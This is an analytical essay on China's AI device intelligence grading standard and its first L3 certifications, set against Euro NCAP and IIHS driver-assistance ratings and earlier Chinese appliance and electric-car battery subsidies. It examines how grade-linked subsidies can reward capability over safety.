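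They agreed on five levels, based on how well a device understood the user's intentions, learned and remembered information about the user, planned tasks and completed them. A device at L5, called "autonomous intelligence", would predict what its user wanted and complete every type of task in every situation.

Leitech (2026), a Chinese consumer electronics site, says an L5 device could place orders and pay without the user's confirmation. For example, a phone might buy a graphics card while its owner is still deciding. According to Leitech, the national standard left out L5 because nobody could say where such unrequested help should end, and because people should keep the final decision.

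That would be a good reason, but there is little evidence that it was the actual one. CAICT's summary of L5 does not mention payment, and the ministry has not publicly explained the change. A simpler explanation is that the drafters could not yet write a test for L4, so they had no use for a level above it. 赛迪研究院 also writes that later revisions will define "L4 and higher" grades, which suggests that the drafters have postponed L5 rather than rejected it.

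Leitech and 张 explain differently why L4 is empty. Leitech blames technical limits, such as the computing power that fits in a phone and the immaturity of software that coordinates several AI agents. 张 thinks the obstacle is responsibility. If a phone asks a travel company's agent to book a train and a payment company's agent to manage the budget, it isn't clear who answers for a mistake, or whether one agent may pass its permissions to another. 张's account is more convincing, because more computing power wouldn't settle who must refund a wrong ticket, and the phone's chip is not much of a limit when the standard already lets phones send hard reasoning to the cloud.

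### The first results

On 17 July 2026, an industry working group announced the first results at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. 财新网's *首批人工智能终端L3级认证结果公布 17家企业共66款产品获证* (2026) reported that 66 products from 17 companies had reached device grade L3. The full list, published by IT之家, includes only 16 applicants at that grade, perhaps because related companies were counted differently.

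| Type of device | Device grade L3 | Device grade L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 41 | 0 |
| Phones and tablets | 11 | 0 |
| Televisions | 9 | 0 |
| Car cockpits | 3 | 0 |
| Glasses | 1 | 1 |
| Speakers | 1 | 0 |
| Earphones | 0 | 3 |

Of the 70 products on the list, 94% received the highest grade that has a test. This is weak evidence about the market, because makers chose which products to submit. Nobody published the names of products that failed, and a company that expected an L2 result for a flagship phone could decide not to submit it. Neither Apple nor Samsung appears on the list, but that doesn't mean their phones would have failed.

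The choice of products also distorts the comparison between types of device. Leitech concludes from the figures that computers are ahead and wearable devices are catching up, but also notes that 37 of the 41 computers came from Lenovo. Lenovo submitted many laptops from the same few product lines, so the total partly reflects Lenovo's enthusiasm for the scheme. With two tablets and three phones from its Motorola brand, Lenovo accounts for 42 of the 66 products at device grade L3.

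电子技术应用ChinaAET's *共66款！我国首批L3级AI终端测试结果公布* (2026) reports that three authoritative institutions jointly ran the tests, but does not name them. The working group that announced the results belongs to the China Computer Industry Association, and it helped organise the 2025 drafting meeting. The grade is a certificate in the strict sense, since the makers did not award it to themselves, and no law requires it. But the companies, the drafters and the people announcing the results have much closer ties to each other than carmakers have to IIHS.

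The list also omits some of the phones that let AI do the most. 张 notes that it left out OPPO's experimental agent phone and the second version of the phone built around Doubao. Some listed products were not yet on sale. In November, 钛媒体 described the STEPX Neo, a phone from the AI company StepFun, as a recent launch, nearly four months after it received its grade. Buyers therefore heard that it was one of the most capable AI phones in China before they could try it.

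### How makers advertised the grade

Huawei and Xiaomi announced their results the next day, and vivo followed a day later. IT之家's *vivo获首批《人工智能终端智能化分级》系列国家标准L3评级证书* (2026) reports that Huawei claimed the first certificates for a phone, a computer and a television, Xiaomi said its 17 Max had a "national-level" L3 certification, and vivo called L3 the highest rating the industry could currently reach.

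These claims are more or less true. Huawei's products come first in three of the lists, but all the results came out on the same day. "National-level" is a fair description of the standard, but an industry association announced the result. L3 is the highest grade a device can get only because L4 has no requirements yet. Almost every listed product received L3, and shoppers who see "the highest rating" on a poster would probably be less impressed if they knew this.

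Some of the press made stronger claims than the device makers did. Caixin Global's *China Issues First Level 3 Certifications Under AI Device Grading System* (2026) called the results a significant regulatory step, though the scheme is voluntary and doesn't restrict what anyone may sell.

The grade also applies to a particular model with particular hardware and software, and the software soon changes. In early September, Lenovo released version 4.3 of its AI system, which improved how it carries out tasks by itself and across several devices. Later that month, Zhidongxi's article presented the new features alongside the tablets' L3 result. The update may well have improved the tablets, but they were tested in July, before it came out, so the certificate is not evidence of that.

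No public figures show whether the grade has increased sales. Zhang doubts that it should, and advises people whose phones still work well not to replace them just to get one with a certificate. Many of the new abilities may reach existing phones through updates.

### What the grades do for "AI" claims

The best argument for the scheme is that the label "AI" had become meaningless. 赛迪研究院 dates the problem to 2023, when makers began selling "AI phones", "AI computers" and "AI glasses" without any agreed definition. Companies competed on technical figures that were of little use to buyers, and their products often did not match their advertising. Leitech has seen the label on products ranging from flagship phones to toys that cost 9.9 yuan (about $1.40).

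Testing complete tasks is a clear improvement on this. A company gets credit for a phone that can arrange a trip, but not for a large model or a fast chip alone. The test also gives buyers some protection against makers that add a chatbot to last year's phone and call it intelligent. Device grade L3 requires a phone to ask about missing details, so the grade rewards at least one behavior that prevents mistakes.

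The scheme's effect is limited while it remains voluntary, because the maker of the 9.9-yuan toy can keep writing "AI" on the box without getting a grade. Leitech expects shops to solve this problem by dropping products with low grades, as it says they did when energy labels became important to buyers of home appliances. This could happen, but the first list has only 70 products, so a shop that required a grade would have few products to sell.

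Leitech's main criticism is that the standard locks in today's idea of an intelligent device. It mentions the Humane AI Pin, which projected its display with a laser, and the Rabbit R1, a small gadget that operated apps for its owner. Neither worked very well, and Leitech thinks most such products would barely reach device grade L2. It also suggests an official smartphone standard in 2007 would probably have required a physical keyboard, which the iPhone lacked.

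The comparison is a little unfair, because the document is only guidance and would not have stopped the iPhone from being sold. The drafters also plan to add more types of device. The criticism becomes much stronger if financial support depends on the grade. A new kind of device could then cost more than its rivals because no one had written a test for it, even if it was safer or more useful.

### Confusion with Level 3 driving

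The device grades use the same letter and numbers that Chinese carmakers use for driving automation, but 张 warns against treating the two as equivalent. The device grades describe how complicated a task a device can handle, not who has to supervise it. The driver of a Level 3 car may look away while it drives, but an L3 grade on a phone does not give its owner the same permission.

The overlap is most awkward in cars, because cockpits are one of the seven device types. A cockpit grade covers the screens and the voice assistant, not steering. *MIIT Releases National Standard for AI Terminal Intelligence Grading* (2026), from the car-industry site Gasgoo, nevertheless had "Smart Cockpit Level 3 Standard" in its headline. The first results included the cockpits of Geely's Zeekr 9X and two GAC models.

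A dealer could therefore truthfully tell a customer that the Zeekr 9X has an L3 result under a national standard, although private buyers still cannot get a Level 3 car. There is no sign that Geely or GAC has used the cockpit grade this way. But the ministry, which objects to "L2.9", has helped create a legitimate "L3" grade for cars whose drivers must still watch the road. Using different letters, or names without numbers, would have avoided the problem with little effort.

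### From a grade to a subsidy

So far, makers earn money from the grade only through advertising. Several official bodies want to extend its use. On the day of the launch, an industry ministry official said the ministry would apply the standard in the 2026 trade-in programme, in which the state subsidises new goods that replace old ones. Xinhua reported that the ministry would also speed up work on a catalogue of AI devices.

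Three weeks later, 赛迪研究院 made the most specific proposal, suggesting that local governments could pay larger trade-in subsidies for products with higher device grades, much as the 2024 appliance programme paid more for better energy classes. Zhang Linshan and Gong Piming also wanted to link the grades to the trade-in policy and a product catalogue, hoping this would push companies to make their products more intelligent.

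In June 2026, eight government departments led by the commerce ministry issued a policy called "AI plus consumption". Geopolitechs' *Selling AI to 1.4 Billion People* (2026), from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes it as an attempt to create demand for AI products, after earlier policies concentrated on supply. The policy supports including AI devices in trade-in programmes and offers interest subsidies on consumer loans and money from a national investment fund. It also calls for safety standards and intelligence ratings. Geopolitechs found that security and risk took up a fairly small part of the text, but attributed this to the policy's purpose, since China regulates AI risks through other measures.

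The policy supports AI products in general and does not set a payment for each grade. No city or province is known to pay more for a higher device grade, or to favour higher-graded devices in its own purchasing. As of December 2026, the graded subsidy is still a proposal.

The product catalogue could matter sooner. If only listed products qualified for a subsidy, and only graded products were listed, a product would have to take the voluntary test before buyers could get it at the lower price. SESEC sees the standard moving towards "informal but influential market gatekeeping", but adds that its effect on companies is still hard to judge.

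Suppose a city paid buyers 200 yuan (about $28) more for a phone at device grade L3 than for one at L2. If a maker expected to sell a million phones there, moving up one grade would bring its customers 200 million yuan in extra discounts. The maker could spend a good deal on engineering to reach L3 and still profit. But its customers would get the same discount whether or not it also built a reliable way to undo mistakes, and that work would need the same engineers.

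For now, such a subsidy would probably do limited harm. Most submitted phones have already reached device grade L3, which requires them to ask about missing details, and a person usually still has to approve payments. The subsidy would mostly reward companies for sending more products to the laboratory.

The larger risk would come with device grade L4. A subsidy that rises with the grade would pay extra for L4 as soon as the standard defined it. The people revising the standard would then decide whether an L4 device has to ask before it spends money or passes on its permissions. If they repeat the 2025 process, many of them will work for companies that stand to gain from the extra payment, and a requirement to ask would make the grade harder to reach.

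## Car safety ratings that limit credit for automation

China's device grades apparently give a maker no credit for letting people undo what a device has done. Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars and gives them up to five stars, does count safeguards when it grades Level 2 systems. It caps credit for automation at the credit earned for safeguards, so a carmaker that improves only the automation eventually stops gaining points. IIHS, the American insurers' institute, rates only the safeguards.

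### How the capped score works

Euro NCAP first tested Level 2 motorway systems in 2018. It began grading them in October 2020, using a method it had developed with Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre. Under Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway Assist Systems Test & Assessment Protocol* (2020), each car gets three scores out of 100.

The vehicle assistance score measures how well the system drives. Cruise control accounts for 40 points, and testers check, for example, whether it brakes for a stationary car or one that cuts in. Steering and lane changes account for 35, and adapting to speed limits, bends and junctions for 25.

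The driver engagement score covers what the maker tells drivers and how the car keeps them involved. It has four parts, worth 25 points each:

- Consumer information includes 10 points for the system's name. A name containing "assist" earns all ten and a neutral name earns five. A name that suggests too much automation, for example by including "auto" or "pilot", earns none. The other 15 points depend on the advertising, a quick-start guide and the handbook.
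- System status covers whether the display makes clear how much the car is doing.
- Driver monitoring gave 10 points in 2020 for meeting the legal minimum, a series of warnings when the driver lets go of the wheel. Another 15 were available for watching the driver directly, for instance with a camera.
- Driving collaboration tests whether the driver and the car can steer together. At 72 km/h, a tester steers slightly to one side, as if to avoid a pothole. The car should resist very little and carry on helping afterwards.

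Safety backup covers what happens when the assistance is not enough. Half the points are for avoiding collisions, and the car may use emergency braking to do so. The rest are for handling a blocked sensor and for stopping the car if the driver doesn't respond.

Euro NCAP then calculates

total = min(assistance, engagement) + backup,

where "min" means the smaller of the two scores. Out of a possible 200, a car needs 100 points to be graded Entry, 120 for Moderate, 140 for Good and 160 for Very Good. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Gradings Explained* gives the reason for the cap: a lot of assistance without good oversight by the driver leads to overreliance and a higher risk of crashing.

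### The Tesla Model 3 in 2020

The first ten cars included a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot. Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model 3 Autopilot* (2020) gave it 91.7 for assistance and 95 for backup, the best scores of the ten, and 36.5 for engagement, by far the worst. Autopilot got no points for its name or advertising. It also got none for collaboration, because it resisted the driver's steering and then switched itself off. The car had a cabin camera but did not use it to monitor the driver.

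The table uses the rounded scores that Nagra (2020) reported for the consumer group Which? in *Flaws in advanced driver-assistance systems revealed by Euro NCAP*. The last column shows what five of the cars would have scored if Euro NCAP had simply added their assistance and backup scores.

| Car | Assistance | Engagement | Backup | Total with cap | Total without cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes GLE | 86 | 85 | 89 | 174 | 175 |
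| BMW 3 Series | 82 | 83 | 90 | 172 | 172 |
| Audi Q8 | 83 | 78 | 84 | 162 | 167 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 91 | 36 | 95 | 131 | 186 |
| Nissan Juke | 52 | 70 | 72 | 124 | 124 |

The Model 3 came sixth of the ten cars (Kane, 2020, *Tesla Autopilot Ranked 6th In Euro NCAP Assisted Driving Tests*) and was graded Moderate. Without the cap, it would have come first and been graded Very Good. The Tesla lost 55 points to the cap, the Audi five, the Mercedes one and the other seven cars none, so the cap changed only the Tesla's grade.

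Averaging assistance and engagement would have been a less strict way to count both. The Model 3 would then have scored 63.5 + 95, or 158.5, just short of Very Good. The cap prevents the car's excellent steering from making up for much of its weakness in driver engagement, as it would have under an average.

A scoring change on publication day shows how strictly the engagement score caps credit for assistance. The Next Web's *Mercedez-Benz’s GLE rated as Europe’s safest automated vehicle* (2020) reported that Euro NCAP had raised the car's assistance score from 87 to 91. The total stayed at 131 because the engagement score was lower than both figures.

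However, Tesla could have gained a lot from easy changes. Under the 2020 rules, a name containing "assist" and without "auto" or "pilot" would have added ten points and lifted the car to Good. With accurate advertising and full marks for using the camera it already had, the car would have scored 161.5, or Very Good. Rewarding an accurate name makes sense, given the surveys on what drivers infer from "Autopilot", but it is odd that a car could move up a grade without driving any differently.

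The cap also doesn't apply to backup, so strong emergency systems can still raise the grade of a car that does little to keep the driver engaged. In theory, a car with no engagement points could be graded Entry if its backup were perfect.

### The 2026 rules

Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), issued in July, keeps the cap, with the same formula and four thresholds. The tests now cover roads between towns as well as motorways, and include motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians.

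Driver monitoring has become harder to pass. Twenty of its 25 points are now for detecting when the driver is looking away or using a phone, and the other five are for detecting hands on the wheel. A system that relies only on steering force cannot earn those five. A carmaker can recover a few lost points if its system locks the driver out for the rest of the journey after about three distractions in half an hour.

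The cap alone doesn't guarantee that a car monitors its driver. A car with no driver monitoring could get 75 engagement points from full marks for information, status and collaboration. If it also scored at least 75 for assistance and 85 for backup, it would be graded Very Good.

A new condition in the main star rating partly closes this gap. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) offers 25 points for driver monitoring in general. When a car has a Level 2 system, even as an option, the maker can earn these points only if that system scores at least half marks in both monitoring and collaboration in the separate grading. This condition is a safety floor, meaning a minimum safety result required for any reward, whatever the autonomy level.

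The condition matters because Euro NCAP publishes the assisted-driving grades separately from the stars, and a maker may care much less about the grades. The 25 points belong to one of four stages in the star rating, each scored out of 100. A car must reach a minimum score in every stage (Euro NCAP, 2025), so a car that loses a quarter of the points in one stage could lose a star. The condition doesn't apply to a maker that sells no Level 2 system, so adding a bad one can now make a car's safety rating worse.

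### The IIHS safeguard ratings

In March 2024 IIHS published ratings for 14 Level 2 systems. To earn the top rating, "good", a system has to monitor the driver's gaze and hands, give increasingly insistent alerts, and respond properly if the driver ignores them. It also must not work when the driver's seat belt is undone or emergency braking is switched off.

The IIHS rated none of 14 partially automated driving systems good, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024). It rated Lexus's Teammate acceptable, General Motors' Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist 2.0 marginal, and the other 11, including both of Tesla's, poor.

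Some systems did very well on particular tests but were still rated marginal or poor because of weak results on others. Super Cruise was the only system to take all the emergency steps IIHS wanted when a driver stopped responding. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* placed Tesla's Full Self-Driving close to the best system for attention alerts. Mueller, who led the work, said in IIHS (2024) that many cars did not adequately check whether drivers were looking at the road, and that many gave alerts too late or too gently.

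Even the best system in the alert test took 16 seconds to begin an emergency slowdown. Seven systems did not combine two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within 15 seconds. A car at 110 km/h travels about 460 metres in 15 seconds.

IIHS president David Harkey said in PropertyCasualty360 (2024) that at least one system had done well in each category, so the solutions already existed, and that some makers might need only a software update. IIHS does not appear to have published a second round of ratings since, so it is hard to know how many makers have improved their systems.

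Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, took a position between the two approaches. IIHS reported that Consumer Reports planned to award points for Level 2 systems, but only to cars with adequate driver monitoring.

### Whether assistance deserves any credit

The choice between these schemes depends partly on whether Level 2 automation prevents crashes. Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, claimed in Euro NCAP (2020) that assisted driving offered "enormous benefits" by reducing fatigue and encouraging safe driving. IIHS calls Level 2 automation a convenience feature, sees no evidence that it makes driving safer, and warns that it can let drivers' attention wander. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving gradings* now describes motorway assistance as "a comfort system".

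The institute's studies of BMW, Mini and Nissan cars found no clear further gain from adding Level 2 automation to collision warning and emergency braking, which supports the more sceptical view.

But the studies don't rule out a benefit, and they don't separate cars that monitor the driver well from those that don't. A system might help attentive drivers and harm inattentive ones, and the two effects could cancel out in the average.

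If Level 2 assistance improves safety only when the driver stays involved, Euro NCAP's cap is a sensible rule. If it brings no safety benefit even to attentive drivers, IIHS is right to leave it out, and Euro NCAP is giving safety points for comfort. To find out, researchers would need to compare crash rates for cars with similar assistance but different engagement scores, driven on the same kinds of road with the system on.

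In Thatcham's own evaluation, *Safety Grading Scheme for Highway Assisted Driving Technology*, Tough, Grover and Avery reviewed the first 21 cars and argued that the range of grades showed the scheme was relevant. A wide range shows that the tests can tell systems apart, but not that cars with better grades crash less.

### How carmakers responded

Tough and colleagues offer some evidence that carmakers respond to the grades. Nissan's Juke was graded Moderate in 2020. In 2022 the company's Qashqai scored 167 and was graded Very Good, after Nissan added responses to junctions and roundabouts while keeping drivers well engaged. Another company's car, apparently the Polestar 2, rose from Moderate to Good after a software update helped its system steer through complicated road layouts. The results list the Polestar 2 as retested after an update.

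Both examples concern better automation rather than better monitoring. The formula encourages this when engagement is already the higher score. The Juke had 70 for engagement and 52 for assistance, so Nissan could add 18 points of assistance before reaching the cap. The comparison is also between two different car models, and Nissan would probably have improved its system without the grades. People who helped design the scheme wrote the paper, so they had some interest in finding that it worked.

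Tesla is the best test of the cap because it had the most to gain from better driver engagement, but it changed little. Euro NCAP's *Automated Driving 2018* (2018) warned that the name Autopilot could mislead people about what the car could do. Seven years later, Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) made the same complaint about the Model S.

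| | Model 3, 2020 | Model S, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle assistance | 91.7 | 96.1 |
| Driver engagement | 36.5 | 30.9 |
| Safety backup | 95 | 94 |
| Grade | Moderate | Moderate |

Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model S Autopilot* (2025) credited the car with locking out drivers who ignored repeated warnings, but found that it still wasn't using its cabin camera to monitor drivers. According to ETSC's *“Wide differences” in safety of driver assistance systems says Euro NCAP* (2024), Euro NCAP had extended its monitoring requirements in the meantime, so the lower engagement score does not prove that the system got worse. The scores do show that Tesla kept improving the automation, for which the cap gave it no extra credit, and did not claim the easiest engagement points.

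Tesla evidently cared much less about a poor grade than about California's threat to suspend its sales, which led it to stop using the name there. The 2026 condition may have more influence, because it puts a car's star rating at risk. In 2025, the Model S scored one point out of 25 for collaboration and five out of 20 for monitoring. With similar results under the new tests, it would lose all 25 driver-monitoring points.

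The problem isn't confined to Tesla. Volvo's EX30 also received a Moderate grade in 2025, partly because it never locked out drivers who repeatedly took their hands off the wheel. The much cheaper Renault 5 received a Very Good grade, so a car doesn't have to be expensive to balance assistance and driver engagement.

### Buyers, test tricks and annoying alerts

A rating rewards a carmaker only if buyers take it into account. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) provides some evidence that they might. In a survey of more than 1,000 American drivers, people preferred systems with appropriate safeguards, which goes against the idea that customers simply want a car that bothers them as little as possible. But people give up nothing by favouring safeguards in a survey, and their answers don't show that they would choose a different car or pay more to get them.

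If buyers do care, carmakers have a reason to design for the test. A Euro NCAP representative admitted to Auto Express that there was a formula for getting five stars and that "everyone knows how to do it". From 2026, Euro NCAP can vary its test scenarios to see whether a system still works when the details change. This should make it harder to tune a car to a particular cut-in at a particular speed.

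Driver monitoring remains more exposed to this problem. The maker submits a file with its own evidence and predicted score, and the laboratory makes spot checks. The file must show that the system works for drivers of different ages, heights and skin tones, in daylight and at night, and when the driver is wearing a face mask. Testing all those combinations independently would be expensive, so Euro NCAP has to rely on the maker for much of the evidence.

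Drivers who tire of annoying alerts may switch the monitoring off or learn to ignore it. Euro NCAP now drives each car on ordinary roads as well as on the track, and its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) allows it to withhold points for monitoring if drivers would find the system seriously unacceptable. The procedure also lets carmakers relax the timing of warnings while assistance is on. A car that would normally warn a driver after three seconds of looking away may wait up to 4.5 seconds in easy conditions, but it must use the normal timing in at least some situations where attention is critical.

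This is a reasonable compromise, although it gives makers a reason to choose the longest delay allowed. A driver who obeys every alert may also still not be ready to act. Tough and colleagues cite a 2018 paper on drivers who wrongly expected the automation to deal with a hazard, despite having "Eyes on Threat and Hands on Wheel", in the words of its title. A camera can confirm that a driver is looking at a stopped lorry, but not that she has realised the car won't brake.

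## Earlier subsidies paid by grade: appliances, batteries and fuel economy

A carmaker with a poor Euro NCAP grade loses some good publicity. A graded subsidy has a more direct effect, because it changes what buyers pay for each product. No such subsidy is known for device grades yet, so the best evidence of how device makers would respond comes from older schemes for appliances, electric cars and fuel economy.

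### China's appliance trade-in

China's 2024 trade-in programme paid 15% of the price for grade 2 products and 20% for grade 1. It covered eight types of product, from refrigerators to computers, according to China Electronics News (2024). Each person could claim for one item of each type, up to 2,000 yuan (about $280) per item.

On a refrigerator costing 5,000 yuan, grade 1 was therefore worth an extra 250 yuan. On models above about 13,300 yuan, the limit meant that a buyer got 2,000 yuan for either grade, so the maker gained nothing from the subsidy by improving a model from grade 2 to grade 1.

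Paying by grade suits energy use because the grade measures the benefit the public wants. A maker can reach grade 1 with thicker insulation or a better compressor, both of which save electricity in the buyer's kitchen. Even a company that cares only about the subsidy has to deliver most of what the government is paying for.

Appliance standards around the world let larger products use more energy, as the economists Ito and Sallee note in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2014). So a large refrigerator with a good grade can use more electricity than a small one with a worse grade, and a subsidy based on price will usually pay more for the large one.

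A top energy grade can also be too easy to reach. Li (2025), in *Energy efficiency of EVs ranked to help buyers choose*, reports that 11 of the first 12 electric cars in a Chinese energy rating received the top grade. A subsidy based on that rating would have given most of these makers no reason to improve, but it would have gone to efficient cars. The proposal to pay more for devices with higher autonomy grades copies the appliance formula, but the money might not go to better devices, because a device can do more by itself without being safer or more useful.

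### How the battery subsidy worked

China's electric-car subsidies are a closer parallel, because they rewarded a kind of performance that can make safety harder to achieve. The national programme began in 2009, and from 2017 the subsidy for a battery-electric car depended partly on its battery's energy density, the watt-hours of energy stored per kilogram (Wh/kg). A denser battery lets a car travel further without carrying more weight.

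Four ministries set the thresholds. Their 2017 notice required at least 90 Wh/kg and set the subsidy at 1.1 times the normal amount for cars above 120 Wh/kg. The 2018 notice raised the minimum to 105 Wh/kg and added more steps, and the 2019 notice raised the minimum to 125 Wh/kg. The table shows the subsidy multipliers in each notice.

| Energy density (Wh/kg) | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
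| 90 to under 105 | 1 | No subsidy | No subsidy |
| 105 to under 120 | 1 | 0.6 | No subsidy |
| 120 to under 125 | 1.1 (above 120) | 1 | No subsidy |
| 125 to under 140 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 140 to under 160 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 160 or more | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1 |

A maker that kept using a battery with 110 Wh/kg would have received the normal amount in 2017, 60% of it in 2018 and nothing under the 2019 rules.

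A small increase in a battery's energy density could raise the subsidy a lot. In 2018 the basic subsidy for a car with a range of 300 to 400 km was 45,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 at the time). Leaving aside the adjustment for energy use, the buyer received 27,000 yuan if the battery stored 119 Wh/kg and 45,000 if it stored 120. That one extra watt-hour per kilogram added 18,000 yuan, while going from 120 to 139 added nothing. The subsidy also had thresholds for range, which gave carmakers another reason to fit denser batteries.

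The scheme's 2017 notice required batteries to meet national safety standards, but it suspended the nail-penetration test, in which a steel needle pierces a battery to cause an internal short circuit. In a separate 2016 notice, the industry ministry told makers to put safety first and held them responsible for the whole vehicle. However, makers got no extra subsidy for exceeding the minimum safety requirements.

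### Fire risk in denser batteries

The fire risk depends partly on battery chemistry. BYD and most of its rivals could choose between two main types. Lithium iron phosphate batteries are cheaper and more stable when hot. Ternary batteries, which here use nickel, manganese and cobalt, store more energy per kilogram. Ternary materials can break down and create a fire hazard at 200°C, a much lower temperature than for iron phosphate, according to *Chinese NEV Policies Drive Transition Toward More Advanced Batteries*, from the Washington research institute CSIS.

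In a speech to a battery safety workshop, Ouyang (2019), who studies battery fires at Tsinghua University, explained how they start. A damaged or overheated cell begins to heat itself. At a critical temperature the heating runs away and can reach 1,000°C per second or more. Ouyang's team had traced this runaway to three causes: a short circuit inside the cell, oxygen escaping from the positive electrode, and metallic lithium building up on the negative one. Adding nickel to a ternary battery lowers the temperature at which the oxygen escapes, so a cell can run away even without a short circuit.

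Chen Qingquan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said that raising a battery's energy density lowers its safety, according to Xinmin Weekly (2019). The magazine blamed carmakers for blindly pursuing density, partly to keep up with the subsidies and partly to reassure customers who worried about range.

Ouyang was more optimistic and thought engineers could solve these problems. Fire barriers between cells could stop a fire from spreading, and a gas sensor could give at least three minutes' warning. Changing the structure of the positive electrode could add 100°C to the temperature at which it releases oxygen. Companies could therefore make dense batteries safe, but this took extra work, and the subsidy's density multiplier was the same whether or not they did it.

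### The 2019 and 2020 rules

In March 2019 the ministries cut the subsidies sharply. They also told makers to pay attention to safety and consistency, as Xinhua's *China toughens NEV subsidy policies* (2019) reported, while still raising the density threshold. The new formula for a private buyer was

subsidy = min(range amount, 550 yuan × battery capacity in kWh) × density multiplier × energy-use multiplier.

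*China announced 2019 subsidies for new energy vehicles* (2019), by the clean transport research group ICCT, applies the 2019 rules to the Roewe eRX5, a popular electric car with a range of 320 km and a 48 kWh battery. The subsidy was based on the lower of two amounts, 18,000 yuan for range and 26,400 yuan for battery capacity. The battery's energy density of 135 Wh/kg gave a multiplier of 0.8 and the car's energy use a multiplier of 1, so the buyer would get 14,400 yuan. The same car had qualified for 49,500 yuan under the 2018 rules.

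The top density multiplier fell from 1.2 to 1, but the incentive for denser batteries grew slightly in proportion to the subsidy. Going from 135 to 160 Wh/kg now raised a car's subsidy by 25%, up from 20% in 2018. In yuan, the incentive shrank because the basic amount had fallen so far. For a car like the Roewe, the same improvement was worth 3,600 yuan before the energy-use adjustment, down from 9,000.

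The subsidy for ordinary electric buses changed more. In 2017 and 2018, its multiplier depended on the battery's energy density, and the densest batteries earned up to 1.2 times the normal amount. From 2019, the multiplier depended on how much energy the bus used for its weight, although batteries still needed at least 135 Wh/kg. This brought the payment closer to the appliance model because it rewarded lower energy use, which is a public benefit, instead of battery density, which is only one way to achieve it.

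The 2019 notice also let officials suspend or cancel the subsidy for a model that had a serious defect or whose poor quality had caused a major accident, according to a clause reproduced in a broker's note from Huajin Securities (2019). In June the industry ministry ordered makers to check their electric vehicles for hazards by the end of October. Companies that hid problems could lose their place in the catalogue of recommended models.

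The 2020 rules did not change the density thresholds or multipliers. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *2020年新能源汽车推广补贴方案及产品技术要求*, they raised the minimum range for battery-electric cars from 250 km to 300 km and tightened the limits on energy use. The minimum density had risen two years in a row and then stopped rising, but the ministries kept the reward for exceeding it throughout these years.

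### Effects on battery choice and on fires

The subsidy very probably changed which batteries carmakers bought. CSIS reports that ternary batteries made up 22.8% of the capacity installed in new electric vehicles in 2016, 43.5% in 2017 and 54.1% in the first nine months of 2018. Before 2017, all of BYD's bestselling models in China used iron phosphate batteries. CSIS attributes the change to the subsidies, and the timing is consistent with that. But drivers also wanted more range, so some of the shift would probably have happened anyway.

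Makers adjusted quickly to the 2019 rules too. EnergyTrend (2019) found that about 85% of the models in September's official catalogue qualified for a subsidy, up from 65% in the previous one, and attributed the increase to product upgrades. However, the two catalogues listed different models, so part of the increase may reflect which ones makers submitted.

Economists disagree about whether the subsidies also made cars smaller. *Attribute-based Subsidies and Market Power* (Barwick, Kwon and Li, 2024) finds that China's range thresholds led companies to make smaller vehicles, which can go further on the same battery, and that this undermined some of the benefits. *Range-Based Subsidies and Product Upgrading of Electric Vehicles in China* (Zhang) finds that range and battery density improved without cars shrinking. Both studies use economic models to estimate what companies would have done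 without the subsidy, so neither settles the question.

The effect on fires is much less certain. China recorded at least 40 fire incidents involving new-energy vehicles in 2018, according to The Truth About Cars' *BEV Fires Encourage China to Get Serious About Battery Safety, Vehicle Monitoring* (2019). But the number of these vehicles on the road grew 70% that year, to 2.61 million, so more fires were likely even if each car was no more dangerous. The count also covers all new-energy vehicles, whatever their battery.

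There were other plausible causes. Caixin's *EV Fires Caused by Fast-Charging Flaws, Chinese Scientist Says* (2019) reports that Ouyang blamed fast charging for recent fires in Tesla and NIO cars. His laboratory found that repeated fast charging could lower a cell's critical temperature from 200°C when new to 100°C when old. Faulty manufacturing was also common. An official at the market regulator said that failures of the battery, motor or control electronics accounted for half of electric-vehicle recalls up to May 2019, and that 60% of those failures came from manufacturing rather than design.

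In a January 2025 interview with the China Securities Journal, Zhu Xichan, a car safety researcher at Tongji University, put the chance of an electric car catching fire at below 0.005%, similar to that of a petrol car. The subsidy could still have raised fire rates earlier. To check, researchers would need to compare fire rates for cars just above and just below a density threshold, with similar ages, mileage and charging habits.

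### Heavier cars in Japan

Ito and Sallee had much better data for their study of Japanese fuel-economy rules. Japan's targets fell in steps as cars got heavier. Until the rules changed, the target was 13 km per litre for a car just under 1,520 kg, but only 10.5 for one at 1,520 kg. A company had to meet the average target for all the cars it sold. Adding 10 kg to a 1,510 kg car that travelled 11 km per litre therefore moved the car from below its target to above it, which helped its maker comply.

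If makers were adding weight for this reason, there should be unusually many models exactly at the thresholds. Ito and Sallee grouped the models sold from 2001 to 2008 by weight, in 10 kg steps. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of models in each group, leaving out the groups at the thresholds, and used it to estimate how many models would have been at each threshold without the rules. They then adjusted the curve on the assumption that the extra models at a threshold would otherwise have been in the weight class just below.

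At 1,520 kg there were about 390 model versions, compared with an expected 104. At 2,020 kg there were eight and a half times as many as expected. Japan then brought in new rules with thresholds at different weights, and from 2009 the clusters moved to the new thresholds. This move is the strongest part of the evidence, because if drivers or engineers had just preferred cars of 1,520 kg, the cluster there should have remained.

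Ito and Sallee estimate that makers added weight to about 10% of vehicles, by 110 kg on average, which made those cars about a tenth heavier. The figures are based on model versions rather than sales, so they don't show what share of the cars on the road was affected. Ito and Sallee may also have underestimated the added weight, because they assume that no car moved up by more than one class.

The added weight worked against the policy, since heavier cars burn more fuel. They are also more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee estimate the cost at around $1 billion a year, but call this a back-of-the-envelope figure.

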